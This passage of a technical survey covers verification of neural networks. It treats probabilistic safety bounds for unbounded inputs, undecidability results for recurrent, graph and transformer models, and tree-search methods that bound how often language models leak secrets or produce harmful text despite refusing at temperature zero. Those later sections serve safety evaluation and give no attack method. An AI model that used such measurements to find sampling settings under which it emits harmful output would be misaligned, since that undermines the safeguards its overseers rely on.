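With linear bounds, PV's rules split the input range of the running example at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 5, in that order. Only the cell [5, 6] is then undecided, so the failure probability lies between 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Three more splits raise the lower bound above 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which disproves the specification at ε = 10⁻⁷. The proof on [−5, 5] could not decide this specification because it treated all inputs outside the box as unknown.

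#### Whole linear pieces

Splitting on units gives the exact answer, even though two of the three linear pieces of the network in the running example are infinitely long. Adding the probabilities of the safe part of each piece gives P(x ≤ 5) = 1 − 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, with no undecided mass or tail mass.

The same approach works for any ReLU network with normally distributed inputs. On each linear piece, the safe inputs form a region with flat sides, which has a definite probability whether or not it is bounded. If the region has only one side, its probability is easy to compute in any dimension. For a vector x of independent standard normals, P(w·x + b ≥ 0) = Φ(b/‖w‖), where Φ(r) is the probability that one standard normal is at most r. The computation becomes difficult when there are many pieces or when the regions have many sides.

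Wang and Tsiotras, who split on units, reduce the number of pieces by working in a bounded set D, where many units never switch and so need no split. If the inputs are unbounded, they choose D to have probability 1 − δ. Their linear bounds hold only inside D, but their formula for a branch's probability includes every input that satisfies the linear inequalities, even outside D. The formula can therefore count an input as safe without proof, possibly in several branches. Counting only inputs inside D toward either bound, and leaving δ in the gap between the bounds, makes the result sound. This correction changes little when the required probability is 0.95 and δ is tiny, but it can decide the outcome when ε = 10⁻⁶.

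### Using a limit on the network's slope

Another approach is to show that a network which is usually well above its safety threshold rarely falls below it. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the smallest number such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d. If x is a vector of independent standard normals, a standard concentration inequality gives

P(f(x) ≤ mean − t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)).

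The inequality covers the whole input space and does not depend on the number of inputs. If L = 1 and the mean output is 6 above the threshold, the failure probability is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

The running network has slopes 0, 1 and −1, so L = 1, and its mean output is about 0.382. A failure is an output more than 1.382 below the mean, so the bound is exp(−1.382²/2), or about 0.38. The true failure probability is more than a million times smaller. The bound is loose because it uses only the mean and the steepest slope, so it must also hold for a function that descends from its mean at full slope. The running network rises first and reaches −1 only at x = 5.

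A bounded computation can supply the missing information. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a set of inputs has probability at least Φ(r), the inputs farther than t from it have probability at most 1 − Φ(r + t). Suppose a verifier proves that a network with 784 inputs and slope limit L = 1 exceeds its threshold by at least 2 everywhere in the box of half-width 5. The box has probability Φ(3.32), and any unsafe input must be more than 2 away from it, so the failure probability is at most 1 − Φ(5.32), or about 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. Without the slope limit, the same computation would only bound the failure probability by the probability of falling outside the box, which is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴.

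These guarantees depend on a proven upper bound for the network's Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives one, but for deep networks it is often far too large. The concentration inequality also requires a proven mean. If the mean is estimated from samples, the result is a statistical certificate.

### Replacing the distribution by finitely many points

A network is easy to evaluate on finitely many inputs. Quantisation divides the whole input space into regions R₁, …, R_N and moves all the probability in each region R_k to one point c_k. The outer regions may be unbounded.

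The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how much this changes the distribution. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, bound it by the cost of the obvious plan, which moves each input to the point for its region:

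θ² ≤ the sum over k of ∫ ‖x − c_k‖² dP(x), taken over R_k.

The two sides are equal if each input moves to its nearest point. After the network is applied, the distance is at most Lθ. A tighter bound uses a separate slope for each region, which helps when the network is flat over a large area or steep only where inputs are rare.

#### From a distance to a probability

A small Wasserstein distance doesn't by itself bound the probability of failure. Every point in the approximation could lie just on the safe side of the threshold while the original inputs lie just on the unsafe side, so the proof needs a margin.

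Let x be an input, x̂ the point that replaces it, and w a bound on the root-mean-square difference between f(x) and f(x̂). Suppose safety requires f(x) ≥ c, and choose any margin m > 0. If f(x) < c, then either f(x̂) < c + m or the two outputs differ by more than m. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of such a difference by w²/m², so

P(f(x) < c) ≤ P(f(x̂) < c + m) + w²/m².

The first term is a finite sum over the points. A larger margin makes the second term smaller but may put more points below c + m.

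For a standard normal, the best 16 points give θ² ≈ 0.0095. They lie between −2.73 and 2.73, and the running network's output is at least 0 at all of them. The threshold is −1, so m = 1 makes the first term zero. With L = 1, the failure probability is at most 0.95%. The network is constant for x ≤ 0, so the points there cause no error in the output, and the version with separate slopes halves the bound to 0.48%. Because w²/m² shrinks only as the inverse square of the number of points, reaching 10⁻⁶ would take roughly 13,000 points, whereas PV needed seven cuts.

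Quantisation becomes more attractive when the distribution is uncertain. If the true distribution is within a distance θ₀ of the standard normal, Figueiredo and colleagues' bound on the output becomes L(θ₀ + θ). With θ₀ = 0.1 and the same 16 points, the failure probability is at most 3.9%. This bound holds for every distribution within that distance, including a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.1.

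The 2-Wasserstein method gives finite errors for unbounded inputs, but the tail of the distribution still affects them. The proof that the error can be made as small as desired starts by choosing a bounded set and weights the probability outside it by squared distance. For a standard normal, the tail beyond ±4 has probability 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ but contributes 1.1 × 10⁻³ to the mean squared distance from the origin. The method cannot handle a Cauchy distribution because its mean squared distance is infinite.

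*discretize_distributions* (Adams, Alwash and Laurenti, 2025) presents a Python package that quantises normal distributions and mixtures of them. For one normal distribution, the package places the points on a grid along the distribution's principal axes. The squared error is a sum of one term per axis, weighted by that axis's variance, so the package gives more points to the axes with more variance. This works well if most of the variation lies along a few axes. For 784 equally noisy pixels, two points per axis would make a grid of 2⁷⁸⁴ points, and the error θ would still be about 17.

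If the distribution is known only through samples, its distance from the quantised version must also be estimated from data. *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti, 2026) bounds this distance by solving an optimisation problem whose size depends on the number of points in the approximation. The bound holds with high confidence, so a certificate based on it is statistical. Any such bound also needs an assumption about the tail, because a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss a point with probability 10⁻⁶ at a distance of 10⁹, yet that point adds a million to the 2-Wasserstein distance.

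### How much depends on the tail

The running network fails exactly when x exceeds 5. The table shows how the probability of failure depends on what an engineer knows about x.

| Knowledge about x | Probability that x exceeds 5 |
|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean 0, variance 1, mean fourth power at most 3 | at most 0.48% |
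| Mean 0 and variance 1 only | at most 3.8% |
| Standard Cauchy | 6.3% |
| Nothing | anything from 0 to 1 |

The density of a Laplace distribution falls exponentially on both sides of its centre. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance as the standard normal gives a failure probability about 1,500 times higher. This difference is easy to miss in test data, because the two distributions differ most where there are hardly any samples.

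The bound of 3.8% comes from Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. For mean 0 and variance 1, it gives P(x ≥ a) ≤ 1/(1 + a²), which is 1/26 for a = 5. No tighter bound follows from the mean and variance alone. A variable that equals 5 with probability 1/26 and −0.2 otherwise has mean 0 and variance 1, and moving the upper value slightly past 5 makes the network fail with almost the same probability. The standard Cauchy distribution can exceed this bound because it has no variance.

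Fazlyab and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality in the same way for several inputs when they know only the mean and the covariance matrix. With n uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, a ball of radius √(n/δ) around the mean contains the input vector with probability at least 1 − δ. For 784 inputs and δ = 10⁻⁶, the radius is 28,000, compared with 31.4 for normal inputs. Few networks will be provably safe on a ball that large, so these bounds are more useful for modest targets such as 95%, where the radius is about 125.

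If nothing is known about the input distribution, the network in our running example could always fail, because x might always equal 6, or never fail, because x might always equal 0. A network therefore has a useful lower bound on its probability of safety only if it is safe for every input, and proving that is a worst-case problem.

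## Texts and graphs of unlimited size as inputs

A network that accepts texts or graphs of any size repeats the same computation as often as the input requires. With exact arithmetic, this repetition can let it simulate any computer program. Many questions about all inputs are then undecidable, as Bollig showed for emptiness, the question of whether a recurrent network accepts no input at all. Questions about probability are often easier, because very long inputs can be rare.

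### Recurrent language models

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies language models with one recurrent layer of ReLU units and rational weights. After each token, the network updates its hidden values and scores every possible next token, including an end-of-text marker. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, including that of the end marker.

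They prove that three questions about these models are undecidable:

- **Consistency:** do the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1? If not, the model may run forever.
- **Equivalence:** do two models give every text the same probability?
- **Highest-weighted string:** does any text have a probability above a given number c?

The proofs use the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. For consistency, the reduction has four steps:

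1. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network can carry out one step of any program per token, using an alphabet with a single letter. The network produces a signal that is 1 at the step T at which the program halts and 0 at every other step.
2. Three more units process this signal. One remembers that it has occurred, one counts tokens, and the third grows by 3 per token once the signal has occurred.
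3. The letter's score is the token count. The end marker's score is the third unit's value minus the token count.
4. If the program never halts, the probability of ending the text is 12% at the first step, 1.8% at the second and still less afterwards, so the model ever stops with probability below 15%. If the program halts, the end marker's score eventually overtakes the letter's, and the text ends with probability 1.

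The model is therefore consistent exactly when the program halts. The same network also works for the question about the highest-weighted string. If the program never halts, no text has a probability above 0.12, but if it does halt, the text of 3T + 5 letters has a probability of at least 0.25. (The paper prints 3T − 5, which does not fit its formula for the stopping probability.) For equivalence, a simpler network gives the letter and the end marker equal probabilities except at the halting step, so it matches a fair coin exactly when the program never halts.

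Training does not guarantee consistency either. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer network trained on a single one-letter text. The gradient is zero, so training leaves the weights unchanged. However, the network's probability of stopping shrinks so quickly as the text gets longer that about 15% of its runs never end.

If a model is known to be consistent, it becomes decidable whether its most probable text has a probability above c. An algorithm lists the texts one by one and adds up their probabilities. It answers "yes" if it finds a text above c, and "no" once the total exceeds 1 − c, because the remaining texts then share less than c. But no computable function of the model's size bounds the length of the most probable text. In the halting construction, this text is longer than the program's running time, and the longest running time of halting programs of a given size grows faster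 than any computable function. If only texts of length at most polynomial in the model's size are considered, the problem is NP-complete.

### Graph networks

A message-passing network assigns a vector to each node of a graph. In each layer, the network sums the vectors of each node's neighbours and feeds the sum, together with the node's own vector, into a small ReLU network. A graph classifier then sums the vectors of all the nodes and computes one output, while a node classifier computes an output for a chosen node.

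*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that output reachability is undecidable for graph classifiers when the graphs have no size limit. No general algorithm can decide even whether some graph gives an output of exactly 0.

Their proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle played with a set of dominoes, each with one word on top and one below. The task is to find a sequence of dominoes, with repetitions allowed, whose top and bottom words spell the same text. For example, placing the domino a/ab before bb/b gives "abb" on both top and bottom. No algorithm can tell for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists.

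A graph can represent a proposed solution, and each node can check its part of the solution against its neighbours. A ReLU network can output 0 when such a check succeeds and a positive number when it fails. The sum of these outputs over all nodes is then 0 exactly when the whole solution is correct.

Sälzer and Lange also prove that reachability is decidable for node classifiers if the number of neighbours per node is bounded. The output of a k-layer network at a node depends only on nodes within k steps of it. With two layers and at most three neighbours per node, that is at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. There are therefore finitely many arrangements to check, and the methods for ordinary ReLU networks can check each one. Such a bound is natural for molecules, because each atom forms a limited number of bonds, but not for social networks.

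Restricting the activation function can replace the limit on the number of neighbours. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) considers the truncated ReLU, which turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. If node labels come from a finite set of colours, each node's vector has finitely many possible values. The network can then be described in a logic that compares numbers of neighbours, as in "at least twice as many red neighbours as blue ones". When nodes receive information only from their neighbours, verification is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Some of the decidability results fail for the ordinary ReLU, whose values have no upper limit.

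### Transformers

A transformer processes all positions of a text together. For each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions in the text, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a transformer classifier accepts at least one text. Verifying a claim such as "the filter never passes a text that contains a password" is a satisfiability problem, because the claim is false exactly when some such text passes.

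*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proved that satisfiability is undecidable for transformers with hard attention, which averages only the best-matching positions. In the proof, the accepted texts list the tiles of a growing grid, and attention checks that neighbouring tiles fit together. The construction gives the network detailed information about each token's position, and it was unclear whether the result also held for softmax attention.

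In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers, even with only two layers and no information about token order. Their construction makes all attention weights equal, so each layer computes plain averages, which is enough to count and multiply.

Suppose a text contains x copies of "a" and y copies of "b", followed by one end marker, for a total of N = x + y + 1 tokens. The first layer averages over all positions to obtain the frequencies x/N, y/N and 1/N. To multiply x/N by y/N, the network keeps the value x/N at each position with a "b" and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The second layer averages these values to obtain xy/N². The network computes squares in the same way.

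The equation x² − 2y² = 1 gives a small example. A two-layer network can compute

v = (x² − 2y² − 1)/N²

and accept a text if |v| < 1/N². Since x² − 2y² − 1 is a whole number, this happens exactly when v = 0. For "aaabb", N is 6 and v = 9/36 − 8/36 − 1/36 = 0, so the network accepts.

Two layers are enough to encode every polynomial equation, because extra letters can stand for intermediate products and turn one equation into several quadratic ones. The network then accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for all such equations, by the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem. With a single hard-attention layer and no position information, the network can express only linear conditions on the counts, and satisfiability is decidable. Whether it is decidable with a single softmax layer is an open question.

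Networks can learn such conditions at least approximately. The same paper reports on transformers trained to recognise texts in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Their accuracy was about 99% on texts of up to 500 tokens and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens.

Transformers that write intermediate steps before they answer are even more powerful. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) studies such models with attention scores multiplied by the logarithm of the text's length. Without this scaling, softmax cannot concentrate on a specific position when the text can be arbitrarily long. A Turing-complete model can simulate any program, so whether it ever gives a particular answer is undecidable in general.

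### Limits that restore decidability

If a text may have at most n tokens, an algorithm can try every possible text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* shows that satisfiability is then NP-complete if n is written in unary, as n symbols, and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary, where a limit of one million takes only 20 digits. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponential instead of polynomial time.

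Probabilistic claims can still be hard to verify when length is limited. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) considers language models that might reveal a secret. With bounded prompts and responses, deciding whether any prompt can produce a leak is NP-complete. Certifying that every prompt leaks with at most a given probability is co-NP^PP-complete. The co-NP part reflects the need to cover every prompt, and the PP part reflects the comparison of the leak probability with the threshold, which is PP-complete even for one prompt.

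Some architectures are easier to certify. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time method for certain deterministic models in which short local windows feed a single global attention head, but adding a second global attention layer can make certification co-NP-complete again.

**Fixed-width arithmetic.** Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that if every number has k bits, a recurrent network with D hidden values is a finite automaton with at most 2^(kD) states. Checking which states are reachable decides whether the network accepts any text. However, a network with 1,000 hidden values of 16 bits has up to about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ states.

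For transformers with fixed-width arithmetic and periodic position information, satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. If such a transformer accepts a very long text, a section of the text can be removed without changing the answer, so some accepted text is at most exponentially long. Satisfiability becomes undecidable again if precision can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, because the tiling construction needs only that many bits.

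In transformers with unique hard attention, each position attends to exactly one other position, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Since the network never averages, its values need only polynomially many bits, however long the text is. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that satisfiability and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete, so deciding them may require exponential memory. They also cite results showing that these models can recognise everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can.

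The difficulty comes from counters. By checking each number against the previous one, a small network can accept only texts that list 0000, 0001 and so on up to 1111, with a symbol and a separator after each number. With four digits, the shortest accepted text has 96 tokens. If the text stacks such lists as rows of a grid, a network of size polynomial in n can force every accepted text to have at least 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 8, that is about 10⁷⁷ tokens, so a search through texts of any practical length could find no accepted text even if one exists.

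The table summarises these results. Unless a row names another question, it concerns whether any input gives a chosen output.

| Model | Arithmetic | Size limit | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model | exact | none | consistency, equivalence and highest-weighted string undecidable |
| Consistent recurrent language model | exact | none | highest-weighted string decidable |
| Consistent recurrent language model | exact | polynomial length | highest-weighted string NP-complete |
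| Recurrent network | fixed width | none | decidable |
| Transformer, two softmax layers | exact | none | undecidable |
| Transformer, hard attention with detailed positions | bits grow with log of length | none | undecidable |
| The same transformer | exact | length at most n | NP-complete (n in unary) or NEXPTIME-complete (n in binary) |
| Transformer, periodic positions | fixed width | none | in NEXPTIME |
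| Transformer, arbitrary positions | fixed width | none | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer, unique hard attention | exact or fixed width | none | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Graph classifier | exact | none | undecidable |
| Node classifier | exact | limited number of neighbours | decidable |
| Node classifier, truncated ReLU, local information only | exact | none | PSPACE-complete |

### Probabilities when long inputs are rare

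Suppose an algorithm can check whether any given text has a property and compute that text's probability, and the probability of a text longer than n tokens is known for every n. Checking all texts of up to n tokens then gives an interval guaranteed to contain the probability that a text has the property. The interval's width is the probability of a longer text, so increasing n makes it as narrow as desired. The property's probability can therefore be computed to any accuracy, even when it is undecidable whether every text has the property. However, if that probability exactly equals a threshold, narrowing the interval may never show whether the threshold is met.

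Suppose a text has a 5% chance of stopping after each token. The probability that it has more than n tokens is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.1% at n = 135 and below one in a million at n = 270.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁶³⁴ texts of 135 tokens, too many to check one by one. The argument proves that an algorithm exists but does not provide a practical one.

A practical method has to treat many texts together. The answer of the transformer for x² − 2y² = 1 depends only on the numbers of a's and b's in the text. The roughly 10⁴¹ texts of up to 135 tokens have only 9,315 different pairs of counts, and three of these pairs, (1, 0), (3, 2) and (17, 12), are solutions. If each token is "a" or "b" with equal probability, the accepted texts of up to 135 tokens have a total probability of 3.89%. The probability of acceptance over texts of any length is therefore between 3.88%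 and 3.99%.

The same calculation works for any polynomial equation, including those for which nobody knows whether a solution exists. If no text of up to 270 tokens is accepted, the probability of acceptance is below one in a million, but this does not prove that the equation has no solution.

A recurrent network with few reachable states allows a similar shortcut. The program tracks the probability of each state after each token instead of listing texts. If tokens are drawn independently, tracking 1,000 states over 135 steps with 50,000 possible tokens takes about 6.8 billion updates, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

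How good the bound is depends on how well the length distribution is known. If the probability of exceeding n tokens were 1/n instead of 0.95ⁿ, reducing the tail to one in a million would require including texts of up to a million tokens. A model's consistency guarantees that the listed probabilities eventually add up to almost 1, but consistency alone gives no way to compute the necessary length in advance.

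The simplest solution is often to check the length of a text before running the network. If the program rejects every text of more than 135 tokens, and rejection counts as acceptable behaviour, then all longer texts are known to be safe.

For graphs, the number of nodes replaces length. The probability is again computable if the tail of the node-count distribution is known and the labels come from a finite set. Listing all inputs becomes infeasible at even smaller sizes than for texts, since there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to connect 20 numbered nodes.

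### What follows for a real system

A property that is undecidable for networks in general can still be provable for a particular network. For example, suppose a transformer accepts a text only if it contains at least one "a" and x² = 2y², where x is the number of "a"s and y is the number of "b"s. This transformer accepts no text of any length, because √2 is irrational.

Deployed networks use fixed-width arithmetic, so undecidability theorems that assume exact arithmetic do not strictly apply to them. However, the algorithms that fixed width makes possible may need exponential time or memory. For most applications, enforcing a limit on input length is more useful than knowing that the problem is decidable without one.

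Rounding can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. The text with 99 a's and 70 b's satisfies x² − 2y² = 1, and the transformer must compute v to within 1/170², or about 0.000035, to recognise it. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers near x²/N² (about 0.34) are 0.00024 apart. The deployed network may therefore reject a text that the exact network accepts.

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. Feng and Stiller fine-tuned language models on planted secrets and tested whether any prompt in a fixed set would reveal them. Running prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of 48 cases, while repeating the single-prompt runs in the same order reproduced every output. A certificate for such a system should specify the number format and how the program batches its inputs, and the verifier should use the same settings.

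## Bounding what a language model will output

Even with a cap on length, there are far too many possible texts to check one by one. But for a given prompt, a language model often assigns most of its probability to relatively few responses, and anyone who can run the model can compute the probability of each. A verifier can therefore fix one prompt, check the most likely responses and count the rest as undecided.

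### Expanding the likeliest prefixes

The possible responses form a tree. Its root is the empty response, each node is a prefix (the tokens produced so far), and each branch adds one token. A forward pass (one run of the network) on a prefix gives the probability of every possible next token, including the end marker. Multiplying the probabilities along the path from the root to a prefix gives the probability that the response begins with that prefix.

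Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a refund on a used product, and the specification forbids the word "yes" in the reply. The verifier starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, then repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on the unresolved prefix that has the highest probability.
2. If the response can end there, check it. Add its probability to the lower bound if it passes, and subtract its probability from the upper bound if it fails.
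3. Add the longer prefixes to the unresolved list.

| Pass | Prefix | Response that ends here | Longer prefixes | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | none | "No" 0.80, "Yes" 0.11, "Sorry" 0.09 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "No" | "No" 0.62, passes | "No," 0.10, "No." 0.08 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 3 | "Yes" | "Yes" 0.05, fails | "Yes," 0.06 | 0.62 to 0.95 |

After three passes, the finished responses that satisfy the specification have a total probability of 0.62, and those that violate it have 0.05. Four unresolved prefixes ("No,", "Sorry", "No." and "Yes,") account for the remaining 0.33. The probability that the response satisfies the specification is therefore between 0.62 and 0.95.

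These bounds are sound because every response either has been checked or begins with exactly one of the unresolved prefixes. Counting every unresolved response as a failure gives the lower bound, and counting them all as passes gives the upper bound. If the model has some probability of running forever, the bounds still hold, but that probability stays unresolved, so the gap between them cannot shrink to zero.

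BEAVER (Wadhwa et al., December 2025, since revised) uses this procedure. It applies branch and bound to prefixes instead of boxes, so the bounds are again valid at every step. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the program stops once it has resolved every prefix and every finished response with probability above ε. Any method that does this must run the network on every prefix with probability above ε, and processing the most likely prefixes first avoids running it on any others. If responses are capped at L tokens, there are fewer than L/ε such prefixes, because the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length sum to at most 1. For 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, that is fewer than 32,000 forward passes.

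As with probabilistic hulls, the tolerance limits each unresolved piece, not their sum, so a thousand prefixes with probability 0.0003 each can leave a gap of 0.3. The theorem also doesn't show that this order narrows the gap fastest, because a slightly less likely prefix may be about to end. Wadhwa and colleagues tried two other orders on a coding task, which left fewer prompts undecided but used 30–40% more forward passes.

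### What BEAVER achieves

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts designed to provoke failures. The table gives the range of average gaps across the five models, except for the coding task, where it gives the gap for Qwen3-4B only. The costs are averages over all five models.

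| Required property | Length cap | Average gap | Forward passes per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No email address from the Enron archive | 16 tokens | 0.004–0.043 | 19 | 3.5 s |
| No match with a security scanner's rules for C and C++ | 32 tokens | 0.25 | 1,139 | 133 s |
| Toxicity scores below 0.5 on a classifier | 32 tokens | 0.22–0.39 | 538 | 123 s |

These times are for 32 prompts running at once on one data-centre graphics card, or two for the largest model. The bounds are tight for email addresses because an address is short and the model has only a few likely candidates, whereas code and prose can continue in many ways.

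A prompt counted as risky below a threshold of 0.9. On the coding task, the interval contained this threshold for 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts, depending on the model, so those prompts could not be classified as risky or safe. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had 155 risky prompts, 25 safe ones and 120 unclassified ones. Bounds of this width can reveal that a model fails often, but they are far too wide to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

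Reducing the tolerance ε narrows the gap slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.268 to 0.224 and then to 0.178, while the number of forward passes per prompt rose from 82 to 561 and then to 4,068. If both trends continued, a gap of 0.05 would take about a million passes per prompt.

A simpler verifier samples responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound, but repeated responses add nothing, and every sample requires generating a whole response. With the same maximum budget, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier on the toxicity task and 1.2 times as many on the coding task. On the email task, the two gave almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes. BEAVER's large advantage on toxicity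 probably comes partly from rejecting a whole branch as soon as a prefix is toxic, which the sampling verifier did not do.

All these figures are for a sampling temperature of 1. Many deployed systems use a lower temperature and exclude unlikely tokens, which concentrates the probability on fewer responses. With temperature 0.7 and at most 20 candidate tokens per step, the gap for Qwen3-4B on the coding task fell from 0.248 to 0.011, and the number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9. A certificate computed with these settings covers only these settings. This is adequate for a company that controls its own service, but not for downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads them can change the settings.

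### Generation as a Markov chain

A prefix tree is a Markov chain whose states are prefixes, so a standard model checker can evaluate PCTL formulas on it. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) labels each prefix with a number, such as a sentiment score, and lets the formulas refer to that number. At each step, the paper's tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches α or it has kept k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a single terminal state.

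The experiments covered BERT and several models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, over horizons of 2 to 10 tokens. The properties concerned gendered words, sentiment, readability and similarity to a copyrighted text. Small cases took seconds, but for Mistral-7B, five tokens produced about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to encode and check.

Gross and colleagues report one probability per case and give no upper bound for the full model, but a worst-case gap can be calculated from α. If the cap of k tokens never takes effect, each step keeps at least a share α of the probability, so L steps keep at least α^L. In one test, the probability that a model continued the opening of *Lolita* almost word for word for five tokens was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B. With α = 0.9, the pruned part could hold up to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 of the probability,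 so the true value for Gemma-2B could be as high as 0.47. The results therefore suggest, but don't prove, that the larger model copies more. The readability test used α = 0.6 and a horizon of ten tokens, which guarantees only that the tree keeps at least 0.6% of the probability.

A year later, the same three researchers added the missing upper bound in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026). They keep separate totals for the probability lost to pruning and the probability of reaching the depth limit of 20 tokens. The lower bound is the probability of finished sequences that satisfy the property, and the upper bound adds both totals to the lower bound. Sequences longer than the limit count as undecided, so the interval is valid for outputs of any length.

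The first case study is a small GPT-2 model that plans the manufacture of machine parts using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The property requires shaping operations to come first, then refinement, then finishing. The table compares versions of the model trained on different shares of the data. Its last column gives the share of test parts for which the lower bound on the probability of a correctly ordered plan is at least 0.9.

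| Training data | Test accuracy | Average gap | Parts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.863 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.155 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.093 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.051 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.026 | 100% |

Accuracy reaches 100% long before the certified share does, because accuracy depends only on the model's most likely plan. In the version trained on 10% of the data, no retained plan had its operations in the wrong order. On average, up to 0.155 of the probability could still belong to such plans, so this result doesn't certify that they are impossible.

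Each part took less than a second on a laptop. The second case study used an 87-million-parameter model that writes chemical formulas as text, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The property checked was chemical validity, which an outside program judged. An average prompt produced 13,150 states and took 485 seconds to expand and 43 seconds to check. On the 90 prompts with at least one valid result, the average probability was 0.248 for finished formulas and 0.084 for valid ones.

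Spieker and colleagues' other averages cast doubt on their claim that the depth limit is the main cause of the gap in this study. On those 90 prompts, the depth limit can account for at most 0.04 of the probability, so prefixes that the program pruned or rejected as malformed must account for at least 0.71. Unless nearly all of those prefixes were malformed, pruning caused most of the gap. For the other 110 prompts, the program found no valid formula, so the lower bound is zero.

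### Bounds on harmful outputs

Two studies from 2026 give lower bounds on the probability of harmful text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) considers one fixed prompt and responses of up to 128 tokens, and bounds the probability that an automatic check labels the response harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct harmful prefixes a search finds gives a sound lower bound, as long as no prefix extends another. The search can use any heuristic, because a poor one makes the bound smaller but never wrong.

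With 1,000 generated tokens per setting, the bounds for Phi-4 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. An experiment with several settings took about an hour on one graphics card. Randomly sampling the same number of tokens produced no harmful responses, which gave 95% confidence intervals with a lower limit of 0 and upper limits between 0.04 and 0.28. The intervals were this wide partly because 1,000 tokens can amount to only a dozen responses.

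A bound of 10⁻⁶ is informative for a service that receives similar prompts millions of times. Some of the other bounds were below 10⁻³⁰, too small to matter in practice. A lower bound on the probability of harm also cannot show that a model is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran this method on 50 prompts per task, it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did, and none as safe. But their threshold was a failure probability of 10%, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method performs on the much rarer failures that Nazeri and colleagues designed it for.

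In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measure harmful reachability, the probability that the continuation within a fixed number of tokens is harmful according to a judge model. They compute it on a tree pruned with the same α and k rule as LLMChecker. They don't rescale the remaining probabilities, so the result is a lower bound for the full model if the judge's labels are correct. They give no matching upper bound.

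Kapoor and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Four models refused all of them at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely token. The measured reachability was still 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models. A model that refuses at temperature zero can therefore have a substantial chance of producing harmful output under random sampling. These figures are only lower bounds, so they don't establish how much safer the Qwen models are. They note that the guarantee of keeping at least α^L of the probability fails if the cap k takes effect anywhere. Even when it holds, the guarantee can be weak, since α = 0.95 over 20 tokens ensures keeping only 36% of the probability.

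### Choosing the horizon, the pruning and the check

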